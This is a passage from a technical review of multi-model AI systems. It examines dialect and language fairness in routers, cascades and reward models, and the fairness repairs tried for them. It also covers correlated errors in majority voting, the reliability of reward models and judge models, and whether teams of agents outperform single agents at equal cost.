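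The strong model, Claude, was still the best choice for every group. Speakers of Indian English got more correct answers from it than speakers of standard English got from either of the other models.

Koul found no significant harm from routing. In the tiers the length-based router chose, accuracy was 0.430 for African American English and 0.341 for Indian English. If each question had gone to the same tier as its standard version, the figures would have been 0.423 and 0.348. The router's choices therefore gained about two correct answers for African American English and lost about two for Indian English.

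This is weak evidence that such routing is harmless. Koul describes the figures as covering only the questions that moved to a weaker tier, but they correspond to whole numbers of correct answers only if they cover all 279 questions. If they do, questions that moved up would have offset some of the harm to those that moved down. The expected effect is also small. For African American English, 26 more questions moved down than up. If accuracy on those 26 fell by 20 points, the gap between Claude and the medium model on that dialect, about five fewer answers would be correct. That is a drop of just under 2 points overall, which a test with 279 questions could easily miss.

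The study has other limits, including that it has a single author and that a rule-based program produced the dialect questions. Koul says the model that checked the questions' meaning was not among those tested, but names Claude Opus as both the checker and a tested model. If anything, this overlap probably makes Claude's gap look smaller, because the check removed questions that Claude had interpreted differently in the two dialects.

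It is also unclear how many real routers behave like this. Koul calls length the most common routing signal, but Moslem and Kelleher list it as one simple method among several, and many routers in their survey learn from data instead. Even a length-based router may not disadvantage African American English. Yang found that text in this dialect usually breaks into more tokens than the standard version, because tokenizers split unfamiliar spellings such as "buildin'" into several pieces. Indian English texts had fewer tokens than their standard versions, which fits the larger effect Koul found for that dialect.

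### When confidence decides who gets the larger model

Cascades can also be uneven because they rely on a small model's confidence in its own answer. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this with multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They used three pairs of models, each with a small model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and a larger one of 3 to 4 billion. They measured confidence as the gap between the small model's probabilities for its top two options, so probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 gave a confidence of 0.2. The system passed the least confident answers in all four languages to the larger model.

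The share of questions that reached the larger model differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. A small model that is wrongly confident in one language will answer questions in that language itself instead of passing them on. On the hardest test, confidence was barely better than chance at showing which questions to pass on. Given one question that the larger model would have corrected and one that it would not, the small model was less confident on the first only 51% of the time.

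Hossen and colleagues then used quotas to send the same share of each language's questions to the larger model. This removed the difference with little loss of overall accuracy. But equal access to the larger model doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, as the team points out, and it can be the wrong aim.

Suppose a small model gets 90% of questions right in English and 60% in Urdu, while a large model gets 92% and 85%. The questions are split equally between the two languages, and the system can use the large model for only half of them. If it picks half of each language's questions at random, accuracy is 91% in English and 72.5% in Urdu. If it uses the large model for all the Urdu questions and none of the English ones, accuracy is 90% in English and 85% in Urdu. The second policy makes access to the large model as unequal as possible, but it is more accurate both on average and for the worst-served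 language.

### Repairs and their costs

**Fairness in reward training.** A developer can add a fairness term to the quantity that a reward model maximises. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, used

U + α · F, with F = (sum of all aᵢ)² / (sum of all aᵢ²)

U is the ordinary Bradley–Terry objective. Each aᵢ is the gap between the preferred and rejected responses in one pair, and α sets the weight given to fairness. F is highest when all the gaps are equal. Gaps of 2 and 2 give 16/8 = 2, while gaps of 3 and 1 give 16/10 = 1.6. F therefore discourages a model from learning one kind of pair very well and another hardly at all.

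Adding the term had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy on RewardBench was 78.4% with the term and 78.1% without it. On the team's other test, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 73.6% for harmlessness and fell from 74.4% to 73.5% for helpfulness. A second version, which multiplies U by a fairness factor, lowered accuracy on RewardBench's difficult conversations from 57.0% to 53.3%. When the team used the added term in DPO, increasing its weight first improved the answering model and then made it worse.

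The fairness term's effect on groups of people is less certain. The team mainly wanted rewards to be even across kinds of data, such as helpful and harmless responses, and F contains no information about who wrote a prompt or a label. In one small check, the reward models with fairness terms showed less preference for stereotypical sentences than the ordinary reward model did.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* makes fairness between groups a constraint on the reward model's training. In experiments, this reduced demographic bias while maintaining or improving the quality of responses. However, a stricter constraint may reduce accuracy. The developer also needs to know each user's group or infer it with another model, which can make mistakes.

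A router that keeps average quality above a fixed level can still serve a small group very badly. Suppose the required average is 0.85. If quality is 0.92 for 95% of users and 0.10 for the other 5%, the average is 0.88 and the router passes. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) proposes a separate minimum for each segment of users, defined by language, region or use. The paper also recommends an explicit rule for any group that must always have the strongest model, because a cheaper model might meet that group's minimum.

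The added cost depends on the group's size. If a small model costs 1 unit per answer and a large one costs 20, moving 5% of questions from the small model to the large one adds 0.95 units to the average cost per answer.

A minimum helps only if some model in the system can meet it. In Koul's test, sending every Indian English question to Claude would give an accuracy of 0.484, below a minimum of 0.55, so the developer would need a better model for that dialect. Dialect is also harder to monitor than language or region because users seldom state it, and the system would have to infer it from their writing. Mire and colleagues warn that models that understand African American English better could also make its speakers easier to surveil.

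**A broader pool of labellers.** Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the preference datasets used to train reward models, and suggest that this partly explains the drop in accuracy. More labels from speakers of the dialect should help most when they want the same answer as everyone else but the reward model fails to recognise it in their dialect. Their labels then wouldn't conflict with other people's. When groups want different answers, a developer also needs a rule for weighing their preferences.

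The labels need not be expensive. At the prices the Skywork team paid, 10,000 labels would cost between $1,000 and $7,000, plus the cost of recruiting suitable labellers. But Mire and colleagues did not train a reward model on broader data, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They also caution that more data would not remove racial biases a model learned in its original training, which later training can hide without eliminating.

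Yang gives another reason to doubt that new labels would be enough. When language models trained on the same problem in two dialects, their parameters changed in less similar ways than when they trained on two unrelated texts in standard English. What a model learns from standard English may therefore carry over poorly to the dialect. Replacing the usual tokens with single characters narrowed the accuracy gap in four of nine models and widened it in five.

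### Groups and languages that remain untested

The evidence covers a narrow range of people. Researchers have studied African American English the most, with separate tests of answering models, reward models and routers. For Indian English, Koul tested answering models and a router but no reward models. Yang measured how tokenizers handle Appalachian, Chicano and Singaporean English but did not test how accurately models reason in them. None of these studies covers Nigerian, Caribbean or Scottish English, or dialects of languages other than English.

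Hossen and colleagues tested routing only in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, using small models and multiple-choice questions. Their results may not apply to larger models or open-ended requests. Routing might work less well in languages with far less written text, such as Yoruba and Khmer, but these routing studies did not include them.

Tests of stereotypes cover more groups, but they examine how a model treats statements about people rather than how well it answers their questions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tests seven reward models with material about age, disability, gender, appearance, race and religion, including groups such as Roma, deaf people and transgender women. Such material can't show whether deaf people get good answers to their own questions. The same is true for people with dyslexia, older people and children, whose writing may also differ from a model's training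 data.

None of these studies followed one group's questions through a complete system with a router, several answering models and a reward model that picks the final response. A tester could extend Koul's method to do this. They would replace the decision of one part at a time with the decision that part made for the standard English version of the question, then measure how much of the gap disappeared.

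## How is reliability tested, and does adding models improve it?

A system that treats every group equally can still give all of them wrong answers. A common remedy is to ask several models the same question and return the majority's answer. Feng and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that one model is often not enough to produce reliable output. Voting helps more when the models make mistakes on different questions.

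Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Now suppose all three are wrong on the same 10% of questions, perhaps because they learned the same myth, and their mistakes on the rest are independent. Each must then be right on 88.9% of the other questions to average 80%. The majority is right on 96.6% of those, or 86.9% of all questions. If the models make all their mistakes on the same questions, the majority is right 80% of the time and costs three times as much to run as one model.

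Adding more models to a vote doesn't remove the failures they share. Five models with independent mistakes would reach 94.2% accuracy, but if all the models fail together on 10% of questions, accuracy can't exceed 90% however many models vote.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models picked the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

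| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A developer who combines the leading models of several companies therefore gets less variety than they might expect. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the true answer and both be marked wrong, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are.

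The team also found correlated errors in a more practical task. It had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with labels the researchers had made by hand. In a simulation, 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if each employer had independently picked a quarter of the applicants at random. Part of that difference is justified, because good judges should agree about which applicants are unsuitable.

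Models also tend to fail on the same questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it examined got the same 160 questions wrong in *MMLU-Pro*, a set of over 12,000 questions, most with ten options. If each model were right only half the time and failed independently, there would almost certainly be no question that all 37 got wrong.

Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper concludes that no method of combining the answers could recover the missing knowledge without known answers to learn from. The majority vote result is not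 enough to support that conclusion, since other methods give strong models more weight.

### When weak partners drag down a strong model

*From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* (Mehrabi, Haeri Boroujeni and Razi, 2026) calls the strongest model in a group the anchor, and the harm that weaker models do to it *anchor corruption*. This harm can happen even when the models' mistakes are independent.

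Suppose an anchor model is right 90% of the time and two partner models are each independently right 70% of the time. A majority vote corrects the anchor when it is wrong and both partners are right, which happens on 0.1 × 0.7² = 4.9% of questions. The vote overrules a correct anchor when both partners are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.3² = 8.1% of questions. The vote is therefore right 86.8% of the time, 3.2 points less than the anchor alone.

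With an anchor of accuracy p and two partners of accuracy w, the vote beats the anchor only if

w/(1 − w) > √(p/(1 − p))

An anchor that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so each partner needs odds better than 3 to 1, or an accuracy above 75%. If the anchor is right 80% of the time, each partner needs an accuracy above 67%.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested several ways of combining models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MedMCQA (medical questions). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

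| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on that test | 77.6 | 53.9 | 33.8 | 55.2 |
| One model asked several times, most common answer | 78.0 | 54.1 | 36.4 | 55.7 |
| Debate between models | 72.5 | 47.1 | 29.3 | 53.1 |
| Majority vote of different models | 73.5 | 51.0 | 37.3 | 57.5 |
| Anchor chosen for each question | 77.3 | 52.3 | 40.6 | 59.2 |
| Weighted combination | 79.8 | 55.4 | 43.6 | 62.8 |

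Debate did worse than the best single model on all four tests. The majority vote did worse than the best single model on the two general tests but better on the science and medicine tests. On all four, the majority vote did worse than the anchor, the model the system chose for each question based largely on how accurate each model had been on that subject.

The weighted combination is the team's own method. Each model runs once and gives a probability for every option. A program then adjusts these probabilities, giving more weight to models with a good record on the subject and reducing the others' influence on a confident, accurate model. The method used 3 model calls per question on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, compared with 19 for a leading method in which models rewrite each other's answers. But it needs questions with known answers to measure each model's record, and it works only when every model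 chooses from the same list of options.

### Does a reward model's test score predict its usefulness?

In best-of-n, a reward model chooses the response instead of a vote, so the result depends on the quality of that one model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures that quality with a harder test than the original RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 examples contain one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model gets a point if it scores the good one highest, so guessing would give 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so a reward model is unlikely to have trained on them.

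The test covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A sixth part, called Ties, has several equally good answers to each question. The test measures correctness more than taste, because human preferences had little role in the labels. Programs checked whether responses followed the precise instructions, the researchers checked every mathematics and safety example by hand, and two language models had to agree on whether a response was factually accurate.

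The leading reward model, from the Skywork project, scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Models that led the original RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on the new test.

Malik and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict how well a reward model chooses answers. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from the same answering model, on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

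Benchmark scores were much less useful for predicting the results of training. The team used each of 17 reward models to train the same answering model with PPO. Before this training, the answering model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and DPO on the same kind of preference data had raised that average to 60.3. PPO reached about the DPO level with reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark. Some high-scoring reward models led to much worse results, especially those built from a different starting model than the answering model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, instead of using the finished reward model.

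Earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse results when the models were used for training.

One reason may be that most benchmarks test only whether a reward model prefers a good answer to a bad one, not whether it scores two good answers similarly. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Discretizing Reward Models*. For the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", an earlier Skywork reward model gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Both answers are correct, but GRPO would compare each score with their average of −10.3 and make "Farah" less likely. The model even scored Jack Sock, a wrong answer, slightly above Farah.

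To address this, the team gives responses the same reward when the reward model can't reliably separate them. It runs the reward model repeatedly with random parts switched off, measures how much each score varies, and groups responses with similar scores. In training on unlabelled prompts, using grouped rewards never led to significantly worse results than using the original scores on tests of mathematics and instruction-following, and often led to much better ones. Grouping will not help with a gap between scores that the reward model produces consistently.

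### How do judge models and panels compare with people?

*RewardBench 2* also tested judge models, which scored lower overall than the best reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. Gemini was better than the best reward model at mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%) but worse at recognising answers that stayed on topic (80.5% against 98.4%).

Those figures compare judges with checked labels. Matching people's tastes is harder. In the Skywork project, language models agreed with the annotators less often on taste than on fact.

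An average agreement rate can hide a consistent bias, and testers look for at least three kinds:

- **Position.** Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A system whose answers always come first will appear to win 60% of comparisons. Running each comparison in both orders brings this back to 50%.
- **Length.** A judge that favours long answers will favour them in either order, so swapping doesn't help. Testers can compare answers of similar length, or include pairs in which people have confirmed that the shorter answer is better.
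- **Its own style.** A judge may prefer answers that resemble its own. The usual precaution is to take the judge from a different company.

Kim and colleagues show why that last precaution may not be enough. In their test, a judge answered multiple-choice questions and marked another model right whenever the two agreed. Style could not affect the marking, but judges still overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company.

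Shared mistakes are enough to produce this result. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, a weaker model is right on 60, and both are right on 55. Both are then wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of these, the judge accepts nine of the model's mistakes and gives it 64 marks instead of 60. A model better than the judge is marked too low. If it is right on 90 questions, including 76 that the judge also gets right, it gets about 80 marks, because the judge rejects its correct answers to the 14 questions the judge got wrong.

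A panel of judges can remove mistakes that its members don't share. Suppose a developer keeps a label only when two judges agree, as Malik and colleagues did for factual accuracy, and each judge is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, only 1.2% of the kept labels are wrong. If the judges fail together on 5% of examples, 5.8% are wrong. Drawing the judges from different companies should reduce these shared mistakes, but accurate models are similar to one another, which limits the benefit. A panel may also improve little on a good single scorer, as happened with the Skywork team's pooled judge.

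Measuring a panel's remaining bias requires comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on a sample of the same answers. The sample has to include answers from each system being evaluated, because a judge can be accurate about one system and biased about another.

### What goes wrong when agents work together?

Agents that divide a task depend on each other's output, unlike voters and judges, which work in parallel. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues studied how such systems fail. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the first version of the study covered 150 tasks and five software frameworks, and expert annotators identified 14 kinds of failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a larger version, in which a language model labeled records of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks.

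The 14 kinds fall into three categories. The last column applies them to the system that overstated a family's savings on aquarium passes.

| Category | Typical failures | In the aquarium example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores its instructions or its role | The planner leaves the child out of the plan |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or doesn't ask when something is unclear | The writer ignores the child's price in the researcher's notes |
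| Verification | An agent stops too early or approves a wrong result | Nobody checks the total |

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples from systems that estimated probabilities. In one, agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority gave way. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

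Clearer roles and better coordination did not solve the problem in the first version of the study. In a passage quoted by *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues also predicted, based on the models of early 2025, that better base models would not be enough to remove all the failures.

The kinds of failure are better established than how often each occurs. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several judge models the same final responses and the correct answers, and the judges still disagreed about why runs had failed. Only a direct comparison, not a list of failures, can show whether one agent would have done better.

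### One agent or several, at the same cost

More agents use more computation, which could improve the result by itself. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore compares a team with the best single agent that uses the same total computation. It counts each message twice, since one agent writes it and another reads it. If four agents each use 1,000 tokens for their own work and send a 300-token report to a coordinator, the total is 4 × 1,000 + 4 × 600 = 6,400 tokens, before the coordinator does any work. A fair comparison would give the single agent 6,400 tokens rather than 1,000.

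*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It gave nine models the same prompts and tools, and tested each as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system joins their outputs without a vote. In a centralised team, one agent directs the rest. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has both a director and direct messages between agents.

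| Task | One agent, % | Best team, % | Relative change across the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | 51.1 | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | −70% to −39% |

The average change was −0.3%, but this combines large increases and large decreases. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the object. The team assigned separate agents to find the recipe and check the inventory, which the crafting agent could already see.

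Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to the results and derived a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to help when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks, and to hurt when it succeeds on more. The formula explained only about 37% of the variation in results held back from the fitting. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each configuration, so a single task changes the score by 5 percentage points. The teams and single agents also may not have had equal token budgets. The paper describes the budgets as matched, but also reports that the teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance.

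Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They published their plan before running the study. The team of agents had one to plan and talk to the customer, one to read and change the database and one to advise on company policy. All three used the same model as the single agent, and GPT-5.2 played the customer.

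The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, its success rate was 28 points lower on average, plus or minus 16. In the two combinations where the 45% rule predicted a benefit, its success rate was lower by 13 and 22 points. The team also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, which was the main reason for having an adviser.

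Yang and Shi limited the tokens that each system could write, based on how many the single agent used. They did not limit the tokens it could read, which favours the team because its agents have to read much of the same material. When they removed the limit on writing, the team at best matched the single agent while writing 5.5 times as many tokens.

A fault in the team's design weakens the result. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and about three-quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run the full test on it. The result also depended on the customer simulator, since switching to the benchmark's default one gave the team a 10-point advantage in the combination that had ended in a tie.

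Other comparisons that Yang and Shi review had similar results. In a 2026 study by Tran and Kiela, a single agent did best or tied for best at every reasoning-token budget except the smallest. Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found that automatically designed teams mostly did worse than asking one model five times and taking the most common answer, and cost up to ten times as much.

The main comparisons controlled for different things, and none used ordinary users as raters.

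| Comparison | Held constant | Free to differ | How the results were graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Questions | Computation and the models' abilities | Answer key |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Questions and size range of the models | Computation | Answer keys |
| Kim and colleagues | Prompts, tools and maximum number of steps | Tokens actually used | Each benchmark's own measure |
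| Yang and Shi | Model, tasks, simulated customer and limit on written tokens | Tokens read | State of the database or device, with a judge model for part of the shop test |

### Using several models to train one

Extra models can also help train a system before it reaches its users. Feng and colleagues (2026) had several models answer questions together, then trained each model to imitate the joint answers. The improved models then worked together again, for up to three rounds. Across 15 tasks, the single models improved by an average of 8.0% and the combined systems by 14.9%. A developer can deploy only one of the trained models, so each answer costs no more than before.

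Variety helped here. Systems of specialised models gained 19.6%, compared with 10.0% for general-purpose models, when the team combined them by routing or debate.

The joint answers were not always better than the separate ones, as the scores for three specialised models show.

| Test | Single models before, average | Debate before | Single models after training on debates, average | Debate after |
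|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 38.5 | 45.9 | 42.2 | 51.6 |
| MATH | 77.4 | 81.3 | 82.0 | 82.1 |
| TheoremQA (university-level problems) | 27.9 | 30.3 | 33.6 | 39.1 |
| MMLU-Redux (many subjects) | 65.6 | 55.5 | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| TableMWP (problems with tables) | 61.9 | 42.5 | 72.5 | 69.6 |

On TableMWP, debate between the models initially scored 19 points below their individual average, yet training on debates raised their individual scores by almost 11 points. The gain therefore can't have come just from copying better answers that debate produced at the start. Practice with the tasks may explain part of it, and training the same models for equally long on their own answers would show how much. On both TableMWP and MMLU-Redux, the single models remained more accurate after training than debate between them, which takes several times as much computation.
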